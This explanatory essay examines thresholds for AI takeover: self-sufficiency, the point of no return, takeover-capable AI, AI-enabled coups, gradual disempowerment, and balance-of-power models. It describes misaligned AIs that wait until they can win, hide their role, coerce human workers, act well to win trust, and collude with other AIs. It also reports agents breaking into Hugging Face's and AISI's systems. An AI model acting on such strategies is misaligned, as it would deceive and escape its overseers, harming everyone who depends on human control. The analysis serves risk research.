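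Self-sufficiency depends both on what AIs can do and on what people have built and handed over to them. Suppose AIs could run a power station perfectly using robots, but electricity companies still employed human engineers and owned no robots. If everyone died tomorrow, the AIs might lose power before they could build the robots. Cotra considers this dependence a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate within about two years of AIs gaining the necessary abilities, and anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

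AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, because nobody would be left to keep their computers running. This would deter them only if they cared about surviving, or had goals they must survive to achieve, and correctly judged whether they could survive without people. An AI with a short-sighted goal, or one that overestimated what its robots could do, might kill everyone anyway.

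An AI could control the world without causing human extinction and rely on people to maintain its machines, as human rulers have always depended on workers they did not consult. It could pay them, threaten them, or hide who was giving the orders. Power station engineers already supply electricity to whoever pays the bills, and most would probably continue if they didn't know the customer was a rogue AI. Cotra agrees that AIs might take and keep control while still needing people for important physical tasks, and warns against waiting until AIs are self-sufficient to take precautions.

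While the AIs depended on human labour, people would have some bargaining power. Workers could strike or sabotage equipment, though cutting the power to data centres might also cut it to hospitals and homes. Once the AIs were self-sufficient, they would no longer need human labour and would lose this reason to keep people alive. A misaligned AI in control might therefore try to become self-sufficient early.

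### How soon AIs could do without us

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could happen within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee discussed why their forecasts differ in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk.

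Lee's view comes from reporting on robots. Around 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still uncommon. Self-driving cars took far longer than people expected to go from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough for a taxi service, and building enough of them will take years longer.

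He thinks humanoid robots have two further problems. Current robots are bad at picking up delicate objects without crushing them, while human hands are full of touch sensors and do this well. Human bodies also work for decades and heal themselves, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. He expects that producing the 100 million to one billion robots needed will take another 10 to 20 years after somebody has a prototype as good as a human body.

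Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these robots are probably limited more by their software than by their bodies. She thinks software was the bigger obstacle for self-driving cars too. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might skip humanoid robots and instead direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

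Much of the disagreement about scale depends on how many robots AIs would need. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of one type of precision gear limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output, which implies that current output is about 17,000. If production doubled every year from there, the total would pass one million in about six years and 100 million in about twelve and a half. Starting now, one million robots would fit Cotra's forecast, but 100 million would not unless AI sped up the growth.

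Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answered that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that smarter AIs could rediscover much of it by experiment. Lee wasn't convinced that the profit would be large, since chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and employ people to handle the exceptions.

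Her answer works better if AIs take over the jobs gradually, while they can still learn from the experts, than if they suddenly have to manage without them. A misaligned AI that planned ahead would have good reason to wait until it had learned what it needed.

The ability to run a society by directing human workers may matter more for takeover than full self-sufficiency, and it is an easier milestone to reach. Cotra asked Lee to imagine AIs with millions of robots and only about a thousand human helpers, who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AIs tell them. Lee agreed that AIs could run a society with human help a decade or more before they could do without it, but he thought they would need tens of millions of people. Even if robots could do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest, and the same is true of crawl spaces, telephone poles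 and forests all over the world.

Cotra guesses that today's AIs also depend on tens of millions of people. An AI that needed that many would have to govern them more or less as a state does, and Lee hopes people would refuse to accept this. An AI that needed only a thousand could manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Cotra wants someone to work out how many people the AI industry could lose today without affecting the AIs, and then track how that number changes.

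## The point after which human action comes too late

People might fail to stop a dangerous AI while they still can. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the day AIs take over matters less than the day it becomes too late to change the outcome. He calls that day the point of no return and thinks it could come years before any AI has political control.

Kokotajlo had career planning in mind. If someone needs ten years to become influential enough in government to get AI regulated, and the point of no return is eight years away, the plan fails even if no AI takes over for fifteen years. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, whose effects come long after people could have prevented them.

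Kokotajlo gives three examples of how human action could come too late. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors who don't believe in the danger will soon release their own. In the second, fairly weak AIs earn so much money that politicians won't slow them down, while their abilities improve faster than safety research. In the third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

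People in the last example could still switch off every AI on Earth, but they won't. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return by what people working to reduce AI risk can achieve, so it can arrive just because nobody listens to them. That makes it less final than it sounds, since people sometimes change their minds quickly. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, after years of racing each other. But President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China.

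### A system that nobody will stop

Suppose that in 2031 a misaligned AI runs the power grids, warehouses and payment systems of most rich countries. It would lose if it tried to take over, so it does its job well and waits. By January 2034 it will be able to win. Replacing it would take 18 months, because companies have dismissed the people who used to do the work. Governments would need another year to agree to replace it, because each fears the cost of going first. The last useful moment to raise the alarm is therefore

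date the AI could win − time to agree − time to replace it,

which is July 2031. A warning in 2033 would come too late, even though the AI could not yet win and might not take over until 2036.

In early 2032, people could still remove the AI if they agreed unusually fast, which a frightening accident might lead them to do. By 2033, they could not finish in time however much they wanted to. If companies had kept trained staff and working backups, so that replacing the AI took only three months, the deadline would move from July 2031 to October 2032. Trying to remove the AI would still be risky, because it might fight early even with poor odds of winning.

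The example assumes that a misaligned AI would be patient. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen gives, as a rough guess, a three in four chance that AIs wanting to take over would wait, or find ways to influence or control their successors, rather than need to strike early in an intelligence explosion.

A group of researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio has warned about a similar loss of skills in AI research. As people withdraw from it, they may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). For now, developers can still stop, as OpenAI did when it suspended some of its training in August 2026 and again in September because of its agents'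 behaviour. But pausing one company's training is much easier than removing a system that a society's economy relies on.

### Takeover-capable AI

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, uses the related but narrower concept of takeover-capable AI, which is AI so capable that plausible action on known human institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Once such an AI exists, making the situation clear to the world is much less useful, because governments can no longer easily force their way into the important decisions.

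An AI would meet this definition if it could take over by itself, or if it could enable a human group to seize power almost at once and then resist anyone who tried to intervene. For example, a misaligned AI secretly running copies of itself inside OpenAI would not be takeover-capable if outsiders could defeat it by making the company improve its security.

Greenblatt offered this definition after someone criticised an earlier one in an online discussion. Under the earlier version, an AI qualified if, roughly, a company or country with it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. The critic said today's AI might already qualify, because a leading company guaranteed to have no competitors could go on to build much better AI and might then dominate everyone. Its chance of taking over would come far more from the guarantee than from anything today's AI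 can do.

The critic thought the new definition had a similar problem. If China were the only country able to build powerful AI, it is hard to see what anyone could do within a few months to stop it permanently, because it could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. China would then have passed the threshold immediately, before its AI was especially capable. Greenblatt answered that delay counts as prevention. He wants to identify when even aggressive action by many parties might come too late.

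This answer makes the definition defensible, but a delay is worthwhile only if it gains more time than it takes to bring about. If six months of sanctions set a project back by a year, its opponents can stay ahead by repeating them, but if the sanctions set it back by only three months, the opponents fall further behind each time.

What people can achieve in a few months also depends on how fast AI is improving. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, which might produce four or five years of progress in a single year.

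### When people use AI to seize power

A coup by people using an obedient AI is not an AI takeover in Bales's sense, but Greenblatt's definition covers it because it could leave everyone else just as unable to act. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Plotters have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn somebody. If AIs did those jobs, a few people with access to them might be able to stage a coup without anyone else's help.

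An AI might be able to help a human group take over well before it could defeat humanity alone, because helping with a coup may require less ability. A president who plans to stay in office illegally already has an army, a budget and a claim to be obeyed, so the AI only has to replace the people who would refuse to cooperate.

Making the AI safe in its developers' eyes does not solve this. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might try to disempower humanity, but an aligned one could be a powerful tool for people with bad aims. An AI that cared about the law, or about everyone's interests, might refuse to help with a coup. But whoever trains the AI chooses what to align it with, and someone planning a coup would choose obedience. Preventing coups therefore also requires that other people can check whom an AI obeys and stop one person from controlling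 too many AIs.

A coup could also turn into an AI takeover. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power, and could not easily use people to control those AIs at the same time. A misaligned AI might then keep the power it had seized. The commenter added that if AIs conquered a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

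### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of the future without anybody seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AIs that are cheaper or better.
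3. People will then lose deliberate means of influence, such as strikes, and also the influence that comes from being needed.
4. Losing influence in one part of society will make it harder to keep in the others.
5. So people could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI ever tries to take power.

Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. Cafés sell coffee because people can afford it, and most people can afford it because they are paid for their work. If AIs did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

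Governments may similarly come to depend less on their citizens. Those that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might too. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, a destructive ideology has always needed enough living followers to spread it, but AIs could spread one even while it was ruining its human believers.

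Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one of these problems will make others worse. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy goods such as coffee, but they would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. People might remain comfortable as their share of power shrank, or AIs might eventually outbid them for land and energy.

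In this scenario, no AI needs a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and there is no first critical try to pass or fail. It differs even from a correlation DSA, because the AIs need not seek power. They do have to be good and cheap enough to replace most workers. The relevant measure of ability is closer to Davidson's share of tasks AI can do than to a test of hacking or strategy, but how many of those tasks people actually hand over matters just as much. People would also keep some bargaining power until AI was self-sufficient.

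The process might begin with people who work alongside AIs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AIs could outcompete people working alone, even if their output fitted human values less well. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Such delegation becomes disempowerment only if people can't take the decisions back.

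### Whether people would let it happen

Larsen objects that "gradual disempowerment" lumps together different dangers. If AIs are aligned with some human owners, they will compete on those owners' behalf and hand over whatever they gain. People will lose out only if something more specific goes wrong. Competition might use up all the gains, the AIs might not really be aligned, or their race for resources might wreck the planet before anyone stops it.

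Someone replied that AIs will serve many companies, governments and political movements, not only individual people. These organizations already pursue influence in ways their own members may dislike, and an AI that serves a company faithfully might help it gain power over everyone, including its staff and shareholders. This is a good reply, but it supports Larsen's request to say which failure is at issue. It also doesn't answer his argument about people who own AIs directly and keep control of them. Most people might own very little, though, and ownership may not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

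Commenters on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* disagreed about whether technical work could prevent it. One thought current technical plans were necessary but not sufficient. Another thought corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, suited exactly this kind of problem. Corrigible AI would make it easier to reverse course, but someone with the authority to reverse it would have to want to, and might lose money or an election by trying.

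Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts like this one treat technology as the main force in history and describe society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. But people who lost their jobs or their political influence would organise, and governments might change course. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* similarly pointed out that people are often short-sighted but sometimes act against their immediate incentives.

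Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. This is most convincing for armies, since no government can make its enemies keep human soldiers. It is less convincing where one government can make a rule for everybody. A country that required human judges, for example, would not lose its courts to a foreign competitor. Jedlička's objection is therefore a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but he also expects that the mere anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, which might leave people with less control than before.

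### Recognising the point of no return

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a disagreement between people who expect to see and fix problems as they arise and people who expect the important ones to stay hidden until control is lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small decreases in human control until they had already given up their authority.

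Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AIs spend without supervision, and how many major business decisions they make, but don't say where the tipping points are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The proposed measures would help track the loss of influence, but not whether people could reverse it. A country that could still switch its AIs off might recover even if they made up 90% of its economy, while a country where they made up 30% might not if that share included the army.

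Whether people can still change the outcome depends on how much they could lower the chance of takeover by doing the best they realistically can instead of nothing. If they could lower it from 50% to 20%, action matters a great deal. If they could only lower it from 60% to 58%, the point of no return has more or less passed, even though a takeover is far from certain. Greenblatt's critic suggested a similar test of whether developers could at least halve the risk by learning now, instead of six months from now, to judge which models are too dangerous to use. Greenblatt thought this was even harder to reason about than his own definition.

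Even experts rarely give both numbers needed for the comparison. In November 2026, Paul Christiano said that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if laboratories built as fast as they could. He added that the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), which reported his remarks, gives no figure for that case.

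Practical tests would give better evidence of how close the point of no return is. A bank could switch off its AIs for a week and see whether its staff could cope. A government could order a company to withdraw a model and time how long it took. If withdrawals took longer every year, or if the people who could do the work by hand were retiring without replacements, the point of no return would probably be getting closer. The strongest sign that it had passed would be if governments and companies repeatedly made serious attempts to withdraw AI systems and failed.

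Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta who signed the researchers' warning, says people already need AI systems to monitor AI agents. This may be a warning sign because it makes people more dependent on AI, but they can still switch off an agent whose records they can't read.

A successful drill shows more than a failed one, because a bank that fails may simply have prepared badly. Success shows that the bank's staff could do without AI that week, although a misaligned AI might cooperate with a shutdown it knew was temporary. Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years and may already be fading. People therefore probably won't be able to name the day they pass the point of no return, though they might notice it approaching.

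Announcing that the point had passed could also help make it true. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If officials decided that nobody could stop AI any longer, they would stop trying, perhaps while they still had time.

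## Whether the thresholds might never be reached

For a takeover to become possible, AI has to keep getting more capable, and some AI or group of AIs has to end up stronger than everyone who would resist. Neither is guaranteed. People who doubt that a takeover will ever be possible usually make one of four claims:

1. AI ability will level off before it becomes dangerous.
2. Society will stop AI development first.
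3. AI ability will keep growing, but power over the world won't follow.
4. All AI systems will keep growing, but none will outgrow the rest.

| Claim | What it would block | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ability levels off | Every threshold above the level where it stops | If it stops near human level, takeover by huge numbers of AIs and a gradual loss of human influence |
| Society stops development | Every threshold above the limit, for as long as the limit holds | Any threshold that AI has already passed |
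| Power doesn't follow | A decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a singleton, self-sufficiency | Automation of most cognitive tasks and of AI research |
| No system outgrows the rest | A unilateral DSA, and so a singleton formed by one AI's conquest | Takeover by several AIs, self-sufficiency, a point of no return |

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity might survive AI into four stories. It calls the first claim "technical plateau" and the second "cultural plateau". In the other two stories, AIs cross a threshold and become extremely powerful, but either their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity ("alignment") or people can reliably detect and disable the ones whose goals would ("oversight"). The third claim has no story of its own, and the paper treats the fourth as an unusual kind of oversight.

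*AI Survival Stories* describes four ways humanity might survive AI. It estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance of success gets 0.5^4, or about 6%. Giving each story 10% yields 66%, and giving each 90% yields 0.01%. Leonard Dung's commentary points out that leaving out a story makes the result too high. For example, a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the 6% to 3%. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) argues that for someone with no idea how likely each story is, the chance of destruction is higher than it first seems, because of how the stories are related.

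These figures don't measure the chance of a takeover. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving even if AIs govern the world, provided people keep considerable personal freedom, but that would still be a takeover. They also look a few thousand years ahead, which is a very long time for a ban or a technical obstacle to last.

### Whether AI ability will level off

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that AIs improving themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often slows down. World population grew faster and faster for much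 of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026, but it is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. Thorstad's arguments are reasons to expect E to stay below 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula for self-improvement.

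*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to philosophers' criticisms, agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It argues that AI improving AI could still quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly become vastly superhuman, but it doesn't show that AI will never be capable of taking over. He notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most accounts of an intelligence explosion. That rate would still be fast enough for AI to pass many fixed thresholds within a human lifetime.

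Some people argue that AI will plateau below the thresholds because larger language models will never learn to plan, or because developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these problems might delay AI for decades but probably not for thousands of years. They add that a plateau near human level might not be low enough to prevent a takeover, since millions of human-level AIs could be running much of the economy and many weapons systems.

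Results up to late 2026 show no plateau. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the freelance-work test have both kept rising. GPT-6 Astra has also worked out how to break into AISI's best-defended test network, which makes it harder to argue that language models can't plan.

A plateau could still come later. Progress has depended on rapidly growing spending on researchers and computers. If research effort had to triple every year to keep progress steady, it would grow 59,000-fold in a decade, and no company could hire that many people. Progress may therefore slow in the 2030s unless AIs do most of the research. But AI might pass the dangerous thresholds before the slowdown begins, or could still reach them afterward at a slower pace.

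### Whether society will stop development

A ban could keep AI at its current level, forbid machine learning altogether, or even forbid most computing. Governments could enforce the mildest version by tracking the scarce, specialised chips that large models need. Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles to a ban: governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, AI is very profitable, and a country that stops still faces the risk from countries that don't.

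They think an accident is one of the more likely ways a ban could happen, just as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But people tolerate a lot of harm from useful technology. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and cars kill more than a million. A small AI accident might change nothing, while one large enough to unite the world behind a ban is less likely and could kill most people.

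Safety work that prevents a small disaster could make a larger one more likely. Suppose that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happened, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI defeats the same measure and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to secure limits on dangerous research, though they don't conclude that people should cause accidents or let them happen. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was a modest test of whether such events lead to limits. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training and the heads of the leading companies called for slower development, but no ban followed.

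Job losses might also turn the public against AI. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation because of worker unrest, though New Jersey still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol under a law that grew out of such worries. Angry workers in one country also have little influence over AI policy in another.

For this reason, *The Problem* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch". Governments would track the necessary hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on how to shut that work down.

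In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that countries have good reason to accept limits. If superintelligence would give its first owner complete military dominance, losing control of it would be disastrous for the owner too, and rivals might attack the project before it was finished. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the others to.

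A made-up example shows why trust matters. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and being left behind at 0. If it puts the chance that its rival will hold back at p, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). It should hold back if p is more than two-thirds, and inspections could raise p above that level. But if racing alone were worth 5, the country would do better to race whatever its rival did, and inspections wouldn't change its decision. President Trump's remark that a slowdown would only help China suggests that he sees the situation as closer to the second case.

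Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems doubtful if the project grows out of ordinary commercial models, which use the same chips and data centres.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how AI development could be limited without a treaty. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking its training runs and, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in the Cold War.

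Deterrence works only if rivals notice the project in time and agree on what counts as going too far. If the project advances in small steps, there may never be an obvious moment to strike, and a sudden software breakthrough might leave rivals no time to act. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a limited attack could escalate into a war between great powers. Even successful deterrence would not necessarily stop AI capabilities from growing, because countries might sabotage whoever gets too far ahead but tolerate everyone advancing together. In that case, deterrence supports the fourth claim more than the second.

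### Whether greater ability brings greater power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do from its power to change the world. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Similarly, an AI would have to prove reliable at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and ordinary security measures could limit its access to everything else.

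They also doubt that AI will greatly surpass people at some of the skills a takeover would need. They predict that it won't do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction seems less likely to hold after an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than elite debaters, though no participant had to take a serious risk.

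This argument works best for power that people choose to give AI, but AIs can also gain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face's systems. Even when people do choose, misaligned AIs might behave well in minor jobs to get better ones, and companies may not be very careful about promoting them. Competition gives each company a reason to trust its AIs a little earlier than its rivals do.

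Physical tasks are another source of delay. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and so do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week. But MIRI accepts that faster thinking would not speed up everything by the same factor, just as a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times faster, because you would still have to walk round the shop.

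Suppose a new weapon normally takes nine years of thinking and one year of tests. Scientists who thought 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in eight hours, but the tests would still take a year. If better planning let them skip three-quarters of the tests, the project would take three months. MIRI expects superintelligent AIs to plan carefully enough to need fewer tests, as designers of space probes do, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that make experiments faster. The space probe example is awkward for MIRI, because Yudkowsky uses the loss of the Mars Observer to show how careful planning can fail when nobody can run a full test.

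The third claim is therefore a good reason to expect a gap between AIs' abilities and their power, perhaps of many years in some industries, but a weaker reason to expect the gap to last forever. The gap shrinks each time people give AIs more robots, money or weapons, so an AI that can wait doesn't need to close it by itself.

### Whether any system can outgrow the rest

AI might become extremely capable without any single system ever being able to take over. To succeed, a system has to be stronger than everyone who would resist it, and they will have AI too, so the capability needed for takeover rises as AI improves. For example, a hacking system that could have crippled the world's banks in 2020 might fail against the defences that banks have in 2030.

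Dung imagines a world with many superhuman AIs, some of them misaligned and completely outside human control. None can cause a catastrophe alone, because if one tried to take control, the others might stop it. He thinks people could be about as safe in the best version of this world as they would be if AI had stopped improving. He suggests that nobody has wiped out humanity so far for a similar reason, since no single person is able to and a large group who wanted to would find it hard to work together.

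Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about countries. If AI improves a country's military gradually, its rivals can improve theirs too and stay roughly level. To gain a decisive advantage, a country would need both an extremely rapid leap and a way to stop its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

#### A simple model of the rising bar

How long the threshold can stay out of reach depends on growth rates. The model below is invented, and it treats capability as a single quantity that can be added up across systems, although real abilities can't be added this way.

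Suppose a system has 1% of the world's total AI capability, so that the rest of the world has 99 times as much. The system doubles its capability every d months and the rest of the world doubles every D months. If d is shorter than D, the system reaches half the total after

log2(99) ÷ (1/d − 1/D) months.

If the system doubles every 3 months and the rest of the world every 6, the time needed is 6.63 ÷ (1/6), or about 40 months (3.3 years). By then, the system is about 9,800 times as capable as when it started, and the rest of the world is 99 times as capable. If both double every 6 months, the system stays at 1% and gets no closer to taking over, even if it becomes a million times more capable.

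A small difference in growth rates takes much longer to matter. If the system doubles every 5 months instead of every 3, it needs 16.6 years to reach half the total. The rest of the world would have that long to copy whatever made the system grow faster.

The system may need less than half of the total capability, though. If one unit of capability used for attack can overcome k units used for defence, the system needs only 1 ÷ (1 + k) of the total.

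| Attack compared with defence | Share of the total needed | Time if the system doubles every 3 months | Time if it doubles every 5 months | Time if it doubles every 6 months, like everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third as effective | 75% | 4.1 years | 20.5 years | Never |
| Equally effective | 50% | 3.3 years | 16.6 years | Never |
| 10 times as effective | 9% | 1.7 years | 8.3 years | Never |
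| 50 times as effective | 2% | 6 months | 2.5 years | Never |
| 100 times as effective | 1% | Already there | Already there | Already there |

If attack is 100 times as effective as defence, a system with 1% of the total can win without growing any faster than the others. There could be a hundred systems of that size, each able to do the same, so being evenly matched would protect nobody. Engineered diseases may come closest to giving attackers this advantage, because one release could force defenders to protect billions of people, though diseases are more useful for killing people than for controlling them. Hacking probably favours attackers less, since defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own software.

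The model also treats the rest of the world as one defender. If the rest of the world were instead ten equal blocs that refused to help each other, the system would only have to outgrow one bloc at a time, and it could start winning after 1.7 years instead of 3.3. But the first defeat might frighten the remaining blocs into working together.

Nobody knows the real values of k, d or D. Today's leading companies have only short leads over one another, which suggests that they are growing at similar rates. This favours the fourth claim for now.

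#### Three ways it could fail

A system doesn't have to grow faster year after year if it makes one large enough jump. In the model, a single 99-fold improvement takes a system from 1% to half the total. If attack is ten times as effective as defence, a tenfold improvement is enough. By one estimate, the effective compute used for training grows about 12-fold a year, so a 99-fold jump would be nearly two years of progress at once. Thorstad's evidence that good ideas get harder to find makes jumps that large less likely. A rival might copy the improvement within months, so the system would have to act quickly. Katzke and Futerman point out that developers would also be most likely to lose control of an AI that improved this fast.

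Defenders may also be slow to adopt AI. Suppose the rest of the world doubles its capability every six months, but its defences always run on AI that is a year old. Those defences are only a quarter as strong as they could be, so the system needs 20% of total capability instead of 50%. If the system doubles its capability every three months, it reaches that share in 2.3 years instead of 3.3. If the defences lag by 40 months, a system with 1% of the total can win even at equal growth rates. Many hospitals and water companies run software much older than that. Slow adoption, which keeps AI from gaining power under the third claim, can therefore undermine the fourth.

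The defending AIs may also be misaligned. If AIs with half of the rest of the world's AI capability stay neutral, the 3.3 years falls only slightly, to 2.8. If they join the attack, the attackers immediately have 50.5% of total AI capability. Carlsmith's argument that AIs restraining each other may be able to collude is therefore the most serious problem for the fourth claim.

Cappelen and colleagues now accept a world of many AIs as a fifth survival story, but they give reasons not to rely on it. The AIs might fight each other, and the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even without defeating the aligned ones. Aligned AIs might also be less capable, because making an AI safe could reduce its performance. Suppose aligned and misaligned AIs each start with half the world's capability, and the aligned AIs' capability doubles every 6.5 months while the misaligned AIs' doubles every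 6. After ten years, the aligned AIs have only about a quarter of the total.

A balance of power among AIs might not protect people. States often keep the peace because each can hurt the others, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could do enough damage to deter vastly more powerful AIs. The AIs might then keep each other in check for centuries while taking over the land and energy that people need.

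The fourth claim also requires a balance that lasts, and it could fail even if the balance held most of the time. Cappelen and colleagues expect the relative strength of danger and safety to fluctuate, because each new ability may appear before anyone has a defence against it. If there were a 1% chance each year that some system got far enough ahead to take over, the chance of this happening at least once in a century would be 63%.

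### Whether years of human-level AI would help

The rising bar helps people only if it has time to rise. *The Problem* led to a long argument about whether there will be enough time. The essay claims that AI becomes far better than any human at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. AI therefore seems unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

One reader replied that this was false for chess, Go, essay writing and programming, among other things. In the 1960s, computers played chess about as well as people, but they took around 40 years to become overwhelmingly better. A defender of the essay admitted that the sentence exaggerated and suggested a weaker version, that once AIs can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years.

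A critic said that this weaker version makes the case for expecting takeover much more complicated. If AIs roughly as good as people exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, then by the time the later systems arrive, everyone will have seen how important AI is, researchers will have been able to study when AIs become misaligned, and human-level AIs will have helped with safety research and security. The critic thought that a three-year gap would make takeover about three times less likely, and put the overall chance of takeover at about 35%. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively soon.

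The defenders doubted that three more years would change the conclusion. One said that the hopeful plans for using the time all seemed wild and would probably fail together. If five plans each have a 20% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. If they all fail for the same reason, such as AIs lying about their safety research, the chance could be as low as 20%.

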